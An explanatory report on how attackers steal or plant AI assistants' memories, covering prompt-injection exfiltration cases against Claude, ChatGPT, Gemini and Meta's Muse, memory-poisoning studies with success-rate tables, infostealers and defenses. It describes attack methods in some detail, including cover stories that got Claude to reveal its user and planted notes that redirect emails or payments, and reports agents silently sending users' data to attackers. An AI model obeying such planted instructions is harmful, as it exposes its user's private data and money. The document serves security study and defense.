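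In the EU, a company whose business includes initiating payments from other people's bank accounts generally needs a license. If a licensed company is responsible for an unauthorized payment, Bridget's bank must refund her first and can then recover the money from that company.

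## How stored memories have been stolen

An attacker who only wants to read what Bridget's assistant has stored about her doesn't need her to approve a payment. She may never find out, because there is no transfer for her bank to question and copying the records leaves them in place.

An attacker can steal a user's stored memories by tricking the assistant into sending them out, taking over the user's login, infecting the user's computer with malware, or exploiting a flaw in the company's own systems. Researchers have demonstrated most of these methods on real products, and criminals have used some of them.

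### Three conditions for theft by prompt injection

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three conditions that together let an outsider steal data by prompt injection. The assistant has access to private data, reads content an outsider could have written, and can send data out. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. The pineapple joke needed only the second condition, because the recipe's author wanted to change Bridget's shopping list, not steal her data.

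Memory meets the first condition in every chat that uses it. Without memory, a new chat contains only what the user types, uploads or connects, so a malicious recipe page in a chat about pancakes could steal little more than that conversation. An assistant with memory starts the same chat with a description of its user and can often search her older chats, so the page could also steal the speech for Bridget's mother.

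Web browsing can meet the other two conditions by itself, as *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains for ordinary Claude chats. To open a page, the assistant sends the page's address to a computer that the page's owner controls. The owner therefore supplies text for the assistant to read and also receives the address it requests. If hidden instructions could make the assistant put private facts into the address, the owner would find those facts in the server's records.

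A company could prevent this by removing any one of the conditions, but people want an assistant that remembers them and can read the web. Companies therefore put much of their effort into restricting what the assistant can send out, which is the purpose of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode.

### Paul's website and Claude

Anthropic already had such a restriction when Ayush Paul, a developer, tested Claude in July 2026. Paul used the everyday chat product because he wanted an attack that needed no experimental settings or extra tools. At the time, Claude could search past chats and also used the older memory summary, which its software rewrote daily.

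Paul first asked Claude to open a web address with his name in it, and Anthropic's software blocked the request. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. The last condition let Claude click through a website as a person would. But a website's owner chooses its links and can see which ones a visitor follows, so Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links revealed what it knew about him.

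Paul still had to get Claude to cooperate. Simple hidden instructions worked unreliably, and Claude treated several cover stories as suspicious. He succeeded with a fake coffee shop website behind a false security notice, which told AI assistants to identify their users before entering. Willison adds that the site showed this notice only to Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing odd.

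Claude gave the site Paul's full name, his employer and his hometown of Charlotte, North Carolina. The conversation on his screen did not show this.

A name and an employer are seldom secret. The hometown is more useful to an impostor, because companies have long used city of birth as a security question and many people were born in the place they call their hometown.

Paul attacked his own account, and the attack worked only if Claude opened his website. The three facts it took are a small fraction of what Claude's memory can hold. He writes that the method could transmit any data, but stealing more would presumably have required Claude to follow many more links, with more chances for the attack to fail.

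According to Willison, Anthropic closed the hole by no longer letting Claude follow links on pages it has opened. This also made Claude less capable at browsing the web. Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying that it had already found the problem internally. If so, the company knew about the hole for at least a short time before closing it.

### Claudy Day

Four months earlier, the security company Oasis Security had published a different attack on Claude. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes three flaws that together let an outsider steal material from a user's chat history and memory, even if the user had not connected any other apps.

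The attack began with a link that opened Claude with a question already typed in. The first flaw was that such a link could also contain instructions the user couldn't see in the text box, which Claude would follow once she pressed Enter. The second flaw let Claude send what it found to an attacker. Anthropic blocked connections from Claude's workspace to most of the internet but allowed them to its own service for developers, where an attacker can open an account, and didn't restrict whose account received the data. The third flaw let an attacker buy a search ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address but sent people to the malicious link.

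This attack could have reached much more than three facts. Luz writes that an attacker could have had Claude summarize old conversations into a profile of the user, look for chats on a chosen subject, or decide what was sensitive. Google lets advertisers aim ads at particular email addresses, so someone who wanted Bridget's history could have tried to show her the ad. She would still have had to click on it and press Enter on a question she hadn't written.

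Oasis told Anthropic about the flaws before publishing. Anthropic fixed the flaw that allowed hidden instructions, which the rest of the attack depended on. According to Oasis's account, last updated in May, Anthropic was still addressing the other two. Oasis sells tools for controlling what AI agents can access, so it benefits from alarming findings, but Anthropic's fix suggests that this flaw was real.

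### Two experiments on extracting memories

In 2026, two research groups also published measurements of how much of an agent's memory an outsider could extract. By coincidence, both named their attack SPORE.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, studied agents that use tools run by other companies, such as a weather service. AI companies keep each user's memories separate, so one user can't search another's. But this doesn't limit what an agent tells a tool on its own user's behalf. For example, when Bridget's assistant books a restaurant table, it might tell the booking service that she can't eat walnuts. Gao and colleagues investigated how much more a dishonest service could learn.

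Many agents search their memory automatically. The software takes the latest text, finds the few stored records closest to it in meaning, and adds them to the context window. A tool's reply counts as the latest text, so whoever runs the tool can influence which records the search returns. In older attacks, the attacker signed up as an ordinary user and sent questions that combined a search topic with an instruction to reveal the records found. Gao and colleagues tried putting the same combination in a tool's replies, but the instruction's wording also affected the search, which kept returning the same records. They solved this by delivering the instruction separately from the topic.

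Researchers built a test agent on their own computers, gave it 200 records of medical conversations, and had it use a malicious tool 200 times. With GPT-5-mini as the agent's model, the tool obtained 80.0% of the records, compared with 30.0% for the best of three older methods the researchers had adapted. The tool obtained 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with a DeepSeek model.

The share of records the tool obtained also depended on the memory's design. It obtained 55.0% from a system that controls when to search and summarizes what it finds. It obtained about 60% when the agent fetched two records per search and 90.5% when the agent fetched six.

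Few people would use the same booking service 200 times. In a test with only 20 uses, the tool still stole 47.0% of the records, partly because it left instructions in the agent's memory that restarted the theft later.

An impostor needs only a few records if they are the right ones. Suppose Bridget's answers to the maiden-name, street and dog questions were in three separate records, each with an independent 47% chance of being stolen. The tool would have about a 10% chance (0.47³) of getting all three. If all three answers were in one record, such as the chat about the speech, the chance would be 47%.

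These figures assume that someone has already connected the dishonest tool to the agent. They also come from a small memory. Bridget's assistant can search eleven years of email, and the same number of searches would presumably cover a much smaller share of it. She might also notice a problem, because in the test with 200 uses the agent answered properly only 61.5% of the time and otherwise returned an error.

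*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an outsider can message the agent directly. Models often refuse when a stranger asks for a Social Security number, so the researchers got the model to reveal an altered version, from which they could work out a short list of possible originals. They counted an attempt as successful if they could recover the true value within 20 guesses.

They ran 560 tests with private information such as bank account numbers, phone numbers and addresses. The table shows how often they succeeded.

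| Model | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.0% | 49.1% |

Two older methods never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, so a model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to a new one. All three companies have since released newer models.

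The attacker needed 5.45 guesses on average to find the right value, so a bank that locks the account after three wrong answers would often lock him out before he found it.

The researchers also placed the private information in the model's context themselves. Their results show how readily a model discloses a fact in its context, but not how often an agent would retrieve that fact from a year of memories. Strangers also can't normally send messages to Bridget's assistant, so the study is more relevant to agents that correspond with other people, as Matt Robb's Muse did with the man who bought his keyboard.

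### Flaws in Muse

An outsider who breaks into the user's device, or the cloud computer running her agent, may be able to steal stored memories without manipulating a model. Several recent examples involve Meta's Muse.

On September 21, 13 days after the launch, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that other software on the same Mac could capture the token used to control the agent. As with a session token, anyone who held it could give the agent orders as the user. Wardle showed this by obtaining the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona.

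An attacker would first have needed malware on the Mac, and David Singleton of Meta stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely. Wardle replied that a criminal could trick a user into running the malware. Malware can do harm without Muse, but taking over the agent might have given it access that macOS would otherwise have refused. macOS restricts which programs can read a user's messages or calendar, and a Muse user may have given the app permission to read both. Meta removed the setting responsible within a day.

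That same week, The Information reported another flaw. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story about that report, says the flaw could have let an attacker into the virtual machine where Muse keeps a user's data and login credentials. An outside researcher had found it through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting flaws. Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse.

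Wardle's flaw and the one The Information reported each put one user's agent at risk. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes flaws that could have affected many people at once. Meta's servers run many users' virtual machines, with software to keep them apart. A flaw in that software may let someone get from their own Muse into the server or into other users' machines, which engineers call an escape. Meta's engineers found several such flaws in the weeks before the launch. According to an anonymous Meta employee and internal documents, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive Meta databases.

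Meta began an urgent effort to strengthen its defenses on August 27. An internal post says the work took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the launch on September 8. The employee told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account, and Meta says it is proud of the work it did to make Muse safe. But Meta evidently takes the danger seriously, because its largest listed reward, $300,000, is for reports of an escape. Its bounty page explains that this is because each agent has highly sensitive information about its user and can act for them.

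The attack closest to the worry about Bridget came in November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes how the security firm NebuSec used a malicious web page to steal a user's conversations and stored memories. Muse only had to open the page, and the user saw no request for approval. NebuSec could also change the memories. Meta had built a monitoring program, Sentinel, to check everything the agent sends out, which should have removed the third of Willison's conditions and prevented the theft.

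NebuSec then used two more flaws, one in Muse's built-in browser and one in the Linux operating system, to take full control of the virtual machine. This gave it access to the user's saved files and stored credentials, and to Sentinel.

NebuSec did all of this in a laboratory and never got from that user's machine into anyone else's. It says Muse's team fixed every flaw before NebuSec published its findings on November 20. Meta had not confirmed this when The Hacker News wrote about the attack the next day.

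Meta had designed Muse on the assumption that someone might turn the agent against its user, and that precaution protected the passwords for longer than the memories. Memories are harder than passwords to keep from a hijacked agent, because other software can fill in a password without revealing it to the agent, but the agent has to read memories to use them for a task such as planning a birthday party.

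Companies have fixed nearly all of these holes, and Bridget's memories are now safe from the fixed ones. But Oasis, Paul and NebuSec published three unrelated ways to read an assistant's memory in nine months, on products from companies with large security teams, so it seems more likely than not that other holes remain.

### Leaks from the companies' own systems

Companies can also expose users' records by mistake. In March 2023, before ChatGPT had long-term memory, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI said the bug might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included billing addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, the same two facts Apple's phone support had accepted from Mat Honan's hackers.

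In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz contacted the company, but it is unclear whether anyone else had already copied the data.

A flaw in Meta AI could have let one user read what others typed. Sandeep (2025) found it while looking for bugs that Meta would pay for, and describes it in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*. Meta told TechCrunch that it fixed the flaw in January 2025 and found no evidence of abuse. In October 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Muse, a later Meta assistant, was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public, and that reading them took no hacking skill.

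A leak of memory summaries would be more useful to an impostor than a leak of raw chats. Each summary already describes one person, whereas an impostor would have to search through thousands of requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas to learn much from the chats. No large leak of summaries appears to have become public.

### What criminals have taken

Wardle, Paul, Oasis and NebuSec were looking for flaws to report. Criminals have also stolen assistants' records, mostly with types of malware and fake software that existed long before AI assistants.

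One theft definitely included an assistant's memory. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen data, found that an infostealer had copied a victim's files for OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its notes in ordinary text files. An infostealer is malware that collects passwords and files from an infected computer and sends them to criminals. This one took the victim's email address, a token for connecting to the agent, the private key that identified the device, and the memory files. Hudson Rock thinks the memory files probably contained daily logs of the victim's activities, private messages and upcoming appointments.

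The thieves may not have known what they were getting, because the malware had no special feature for OpenClaw and collected only certain types of file and folder. Hudson Rock said it "inadvertently struck gold", in a statement The Hacker News (2026) quoted in February. The stolen token would have let someone control the agent remotely only if the victim's computer accepted such connections from the internet. The memory files were text files, so anyone who had them could read them without the token.

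Hudson Rock predicted that malware makers would soon add features for stealing from AI agents. By October, criminals had malware aimed at AI accounts. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Symantec about malware that can steal keys and tokens for coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) describes Check Point's discovery of Aokigahara, which targets logins and live sessions for Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. It also looks for access to cloud services and software developers' secrets. These targets suggest that its makers care more about computing power and company systems than about the personal details an assistant remembers.

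In late August, Anthropic warned that infostealers were taking the session cookies that keep people signed in to Claude (Arntz, 2026, *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*). The thieves used the accounts to run their own work on the victims' paid allowances. They didn't have to log in because the stolen sessions were already authenticated (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Warning*). Someone signed in as the user can ordinarily open her past chats and saved memories, so the thieves could probably have read them too, but the reported harm was to the victims' usage limits.

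Malicious browser extensions have collected chats from far more people. Microsoft investigated extensions in the Chrome Web Store that posed as AI assistants and had been installed about 900,000 times. It found them active in more than 20,000 organizations. The extensions recorded the web addresses users visited and parts of their conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Users could turn the collection off at first, but later updates turned it back on. In June, G DATA (2026) described other extensions that steal AI chats, including Urban VPN, which its makers advertised as a privacy tool.

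Such an extension can record conversations without breaking into the assistant's memory. If Bridget had installed one in January, it could have recorded the conversation about the speech as she typed it, and by December the extension's owner might have had a record of her year much like the assistant's. Deleting her saved memories would not have removed his copy.

Neither Hudson Rock nor Microsoft reports that anyone used the stolen records to impersonate a victim. There also seems to be no public case of identity theft that investigators traced to an assistant's memory. This may be because thieves have easier ways to make money from a stolen AI account, such as using up its allowance or selling access to it, and can get personal details elsewhere.

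Criminals seem to be taking more interest in whole profiles of their victims. *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* (Sims, 2026) describes Volta-Autodoxer, malware that uses language models to sort and evaluate stolen data, from passwords to Uber Eats receipts. Few of the hijackers in Google's 2018 study had pieced together a victim's details from different places, and this malware automates that work. It makes an assistant's memory less special, because a thief with access to Bridget's laptop could assemble much of the same profile from her files. But a thief who wants such a profile would also have good reason to steal one that an assistant had already written.

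The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because one would be hard to recognize. If a caller gave Bridget's credit union the name of her childhood dog, the employee would accept the answer. Bridget might notice money missing a week later, but neither she nor the credit union could easily tell whether the caller had read her assistant's memory, found an old post by her sister, or guessed.

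## False memories planted to steal data or trigger actions

A thief who copies the memories stored by Bridget's assistant gets only what they contain that day. If he can add his own entry, he can also affect her future conversations. This attack, called memory poisoning, redirected users' transfers in the ElizaOS study.

Suppose that in September Bridget, who has no accountant, asks her assistant to summarize an insurance brochure. Hidden text in the brochure leads the assistant to save a note that she wants her accountant copied in on anything about money, along with an email address that belongs to the attacker. The summary is accurate, and nothing else happens until December, when Bridget asks for advice about a loan and mentions her salary, her bank and what she owes. The assistant emails all of it to the attacker's address.

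An ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the conversation in which the assistant read the malicious text, but one stored in memory can affect every later conversation until somebody removes it. Bridget needed to open the brochure only once. The delay also makes the cause hard to find, because by December she has probably deleted the brochure and has no reason to connect it with the loan.

The user may not be able to see the false note. If the assistant keeps a list of saved facts, she could find it there. But Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo* that memory systems that search an index of old conversations may not let users inspect that index.

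A model can also be more likely to follow a malicious instruction once it is stored in memory. Developers often put retrieved memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, and they train models to prioritize the system prompt over web pages. A stored instruction can therefore get past defenses built for untrusted pages and emails.

### What has to go right for the attacker

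The attack on Bridget works only if the software writes the false note to memory, keeps it until December and retrieves it when she mentions the loan, and the assistant then acts on it.

The attacker first has to get the assistant to read his text, and he usually can't tell whether the assistant stored it. Software that saves whole conversations may keep the text word for word, while software that extracts short facts may drop or garble the instruction in it.

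The note then has to last. Bridget might notice it and delete it, or the software might leave it out the next time it rewrites her summary.

If the software retrieves only memories related to the latest message, it is more likely to retrieve a note about an accountant when Bridget asks about a loan than when she asks about pancakes. Some products put every saved memory into every conversation, so the note would be included whatever she asked.

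Finally, the attack works only if the model follows the note and the product allows the action. If Bridget's assistant couldn't send email, or asked her before sending each message, the attack could fail even with the false note in its memory.

### Early attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed his report, classing the problem as a model safety issue, not a security issue. A month later he sent a demonstration, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user typed and every answer to an outside server, in that conversation and all later ones.

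The attack sent the data out through a vulnerability that Rehberger had first reported in April 2023. OpenAI partly fixed it in the web version that December, but then released the Mac app with the same vulnerability. A September 2024 fix to the Mac app blocked this way of sending data out, but websites and documents could still plant false memories.

Google had tried to prevent planted memories by generally stopping Gemini from saving memories while it was working on an outside document. In early 2025, Rehberger showed a way around this in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. His document delayed the save until the user answered a harmless follow-up question, so Gemini treated it as the user's request. Gemini recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

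Google rated the likelihood and impact as low and let the product team decide whether to fix the problem. Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved memories when it added one, so an attentive user could have caught the false entries. Rehberger accepted that the attack might be rare but thought it could still do serious harm to the person affected.

By September 2025 OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT's use of memory alongside the user's connected accounts. Once ChatGPT had used Gmail in a chat, for example, it couldn't use memory in that chat. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes how the company got around this restriction by reversing the order, since ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the connected account.

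Radware showed that ChatGPT could store two false rules after a user shared a single malicious file. One made it check for an email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it before answering any message. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

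Radware reported the flaws on September 26, and OpenAI released a fix on December 16, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*. When it announced the attack in January, Radware (2026) stressed that everything malicious happened on OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or an employer's network would have recorded nothing. Radware sells such software, but the point is fair for any cloud-based assistant.

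*When AI Remembers Too Much* (Unit 42, October 2025) describes an attack on memory summaries. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel chatbot with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making AI agents. When a session ends, a language model summarizes it, and the summary becomes part of the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

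Unit 42 made a web page about national parks and hid text in it that changed what went into the summary. The chatbot behaved normally while the user asked about the parks. In later sessions it secretly sent the user's conversation history to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

Unit 42 had left Amazon's protection against prompt attacks turned off, and Amazon replied that turning it on would be effective. Unit 42 agrees that the platform itself has no flaw. The demonstration is therefore mainly a warning about chatbots whose developers add memory without the protection, and users cannot easily tell which ones these are.

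### An attack that starts when the user mentions money

Each of these demonstrations involved one product and showed little about how often such attacks succeed. Piet and colleagues measured this with a simulated assistant that could search an inbox and send, forward and answer email. The attacker sent it one message. If the attack worked, the assistant stored a hidden instruction while reading the inbox, behaved normally for a long time, and then emailed the attacker what the user said about a sensitive topic.

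The conversations covered finance, health, law, tax and identity. In one identity conversation, the simulated user gave a driver's license number and the last four digits of a Social Security number. In a finance conversation, the user named a bank and a lender and gave an income, a savings balance and the amount left on a loan.

The researchers used software to write the malicious emails. It tested each draft on a practice version of the assistant, got comments from a language model on why the draft failed, and tried again. The researchers tested the best email for each topic on four new cases, for a total of 20 cases for each kind of memory. The assistant went through 100 harmless sessions between reading the email and hearing about the sensitive topic. The table shows the attack success rates without any special defenses.

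| Kind of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| List of saved facts | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and searches them | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Full text of recent conversations | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The attack almost never worked on an assistant without memory (top row). The GPT-5 column probably understates the danger, because the researchers reused emails tuned for GPT-5 mini. Tuning them for GPT-5 would have cost too much.

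The order of the harmless sessions affected the attack, though the sessions did not steadily weaken it. The researchers tested 20 random orders of the 100 sessions on an assistant that kept the full text of recent conversations. The attack always succeeded with 14 of the orders and did much worse with the other six. An attacker who sent Bridget such an email could not control what she talked about in the meantime.

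These conditions were favorable for an attacker. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory, although Piet and colleagues argue that a real attacker could learn much of this by experimenting with a similar product. The users were simulated and always eventually raised the sensitive topic. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. The defenses the researchers tried cut most of the success rates to 5% or less, but also made the assistants less useful.

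### Why the success rates have to be multiplied

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the stages of an attack separately. Their attacker knew less than the one in Trojan Hippo because he couldn't see the assistant's system prompt or the user's memories. He used the same wording to plant many different false memories.

The researchers paired 700 documents, including news articles, court decisions and computer code, with false memories. Of the memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal life, such as owing $47,000 in credit card debt. The other 200 were meant to change what an agent did, for example where it uploaded the user's files.

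When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about the user and 91.5% of those aimed at an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. These figures cover only the writing stage. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each rate after the first covers only the attempts that passed the previous stage, so multiplying the rates is correct even if the stages aren't independent.

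The next table applies this to a separate test of 100 false memories per model, all meant to influence an agent's actions. The user later asked for help with something related to the false memory, and another language model chose which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it, if stored | Acted on it, if retrieved | Whole attack succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
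| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |

Claude was by far the safest of the five models in this test because it stopped nearly every attack at the first stage, storing only three of the 100 false memories. It then retrieved and acted on all three, so the middle columns alone make it look like the most vulnerable model.

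When the user's later request had nothing to do with the false memory, the whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the success rate was about 2% (0.85 × 0.20 × 0.118). It rose to 11% when the software put every memory into the conversation instead of choosing the relevant ones.

The formula leaves out the chance, which the study didn't measure, that the user or the software removes the false memory before it does harm. If a false note in Bridget's memory had a 70% chance of lasting until she asked a related question, GPT-5.5's 65% would fall to about 46%.

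False memories that told an agent to send out private data were among the hardest to plant. But once retrieved, they were the kind agents followed most often, between 44% and 67% of the time depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that models follow false memories that look like useful background to the task. An instruction to send a file looks much like the instructions an agent routinely gets.

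When Claude didn't store a false memory about the user, it openly refused in about 42% of cases, compared with about 4% for Gemini. Claude sometimes explained that the document contained a hidden instruction. Such a warning would give Bridget reason to suspect whoever sent her the brochure.

The researchers also took attacks that had worked in their experiments and tried them by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22. This shows that the results weren't just a product of the laboratory setup, which was a concern because the setup relied partly on leaked or reconstructed system prompts. The figures don't measure how often a new attack would work, because the researchers chose ones that had already succeeded.

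### Newer models and longer histories

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems. In each run, the agent did a series of tasks, such as banking and travel planning, and read one false instruction along the way. The runs most relevant to Bridget began with about 50 harmless conversations in memory.

| Memory system | Stored the instruction | Retrieved it, per later task | Followed it, per later task | Followed it at least once in a run |
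| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, yet the agent seldom followed it in any particular task. The harmless conversations helped, since the instruction was retrieved and followed less often than in similar runs that started with an empty memory. This seems to conflict with Trojan Hippo, where 100 harmless sessions made little difference. The results probably differ because the user in Trojan Hippo always ended up discussing the attacker's chosen topic, whereas many of the tasks in MemoryDojo were unrelated to the false instruction.

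The last two columns show that a low rate per conversation can be misleading. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45.2% of runs. Bridget talks to her assistant most days, so a false note that rarely affects a conversation would still have hundreds of chances to do so in a year.

An agent that follows a false instruction may store a record of what it did, and that record then contains the instruction too. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. If Bridget deleted the original note, others like it could remain.

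A user may not notice anything wrong. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a note naming the wrong company to reimburse in future expense summaries. Someone removes the note, but the agent has stored the rule and later writes a complete, tidy summary that names the wrong company.

The researchers tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that had stored a false rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In about 56% of cases, the agent followed the rule, finished its task and showed no odd behavior. Storing such rules may have been easier in the experiment than in ordinary use, because the user had asked the agent to adopt a working convention from the material.

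Wang and colleagues separately tested Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller current models. A picture on a seller's web page contained an instruction to remember to rank that seller's product first in future. Haiku stored the rule 52.5% of the time and put the product first in 40% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% when the picture contained no instruction. Newer models are evidently still vulnerable, although ranking a product is less sensitive than making a payment. Nobody appears to have published comparable tests of the strongest models released this fall.

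### What planted memories add to identity theft

Claude never saves government ID or financial account numbers to memory, but a planted instruction could still make it send such a number to the attacker when the user types one into a chat, without the attacker needing to know when that will happen.

The finance conversations in Trojan Hippo are a good example of what the attacker might receive. The user's bank, lender and loan balance are the kind of facts used in dynamic security questions, and they were up to date because the user had just typed them.

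A false memory can also change whom the assistant trusts. When Bridget's assistant received a false gas bill for $163, it could have compared the new bank details with the ones it used last month. But if its memory contained a false note that the gas company had changed banks, the bill would look genuine. The assistant might even send payments for real gas bills to the attacker. A false note could also list a stranger's email address as her sister's, or the wrong phone number for her bank.

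One false entry could defeat several checks that rely on the same memory, which strengthens the premise of dependence. If Bridget asked the assistant about the new account details and it confirmed the change, she would also be less likely to stop a payment to the wrong account.

People already poison assistants' memories outside the laboratory. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on attempts to plant product recommendations for profit. There seems to be no public case of a criminal using a planted memory to impersonate someone or redirect their payments.

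## Protecting the memory itself

An assistant that stores less gives a thief less to steal, which weakens the premise of concentration. Companies can also make it harder for outsiders to get text into the memory or private facts out of it, which weakens the premise of reach. Each defense has a drawback for the user, usually that the memory becomes less useful.

### Storing less

An assistant can refuse to save certain kinds of facts, as Claude does with government ID numbers. Rehberger's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, on Embrace The Red, includes the instructions Anthropic gave Claude in spring 2026 for editing memories, which also ruled out storing passwords. A model can fail to follow an instruction, but ordinary software could also catch most ID and card numbers because they have fixed formats.

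The rule doesn't cover the facts used to answer security questions. A ban on saving the names of relatives, pets and streets would protect Bridget's answers, but her assistant would have to ask who her mother was every time Bridget mentioned her.

An expiry date would remove old facts of every kind. If Bridget's assistant deleted everything after 90 days, a thief who got in during December would find nothing from before September, so the birthday speech with her mother's maiden name would be gone. But Bridget asked for that speech again in June, five months after she wrote it, and the assistant wouldn't have had it. Some systems instead delete the memories they have used least or least recently. Lin and colleagues warn that this can keep malicious entries while discarding legitimate ones.

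A temporary chat in ChatGPT neither uses saved memories nor adds to them, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. This works when the user knows beforehand that a conversation will be sensitive. Bridget didn't know that in January, when she thought she was just getting help with a speech.

She could delete facts afterward, but a fact often survives in summaries and notes that the software based on it. Lin and colleagues describe an experimental system, LinEra, that records which parts of a conversation each memory came from. Deleting a part makes every memory based on it unreadable. Researchers tested this on ten long conversations by deleting 1% of the messages. When the system had summarized whole sessions, it lost 73.0% of its memories, because deleting one message could make the summary of an entire session unreadable. Its score for answering questions about the conversations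 fell from 27.8 to 13.8 until it could write new summaries. When it had summarized only four messages at a time, it lost 3.8% of its memories and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. If an assistant keeps one long summary of Bridget, it would therefore be hard to remove her mother's maiden name thoroughly without rewriting most of what the assistant has stored about her.

### Checking what goes into memory

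In June 2026 Microsoft described how it protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Before Copilot saves a memory, software trained to recognize prompt injections inspects the content and removes anything malicious. A separate check, Task Adherence, compares an attempt to save a memory with what the user asked for. If Bridget asked for a summary of an insurance brochure and the assistant tried to record that she had an accountant, the mismatch should reveal the attack. Microsoft doesn't report how often either check works. It based the account on flaws that Rehberger and two other researchers had found, so it had seen real attempts succeed.

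Anthropic also included a check of this kind in its instructions to Claude, telling it never to store "verbatim commands", such as an order to open a certain web address with every message, and to look for conflicts with existing entries before adding a new one.

Rehberger tested Claude Opus 4.7 with an image that contained a puzzle and false information about him. In five of ten attempts, Claude saved the false information, including that he was a 43-year-old NASA astronaut named Neo. In all ten, it either suspected an attack or questioned whether it should save the facts. He found it harder to get Claude to store instructions than facts, which fits the rule against commands. Anthropic closed his report as a safety issue, much as OpenAI had done with his first report on ChatGPT in 2024. The test was small, with ten attempts using one image, and Anthropic has released newer models since.

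Still, the test points to a general weakness, which is that a filter that looks for commands is unlikely to stop a plain false statement. "The gas company has changed banks" contains no command, and an assistant that pays bills should remember it if it's true. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past the content screening it tested.

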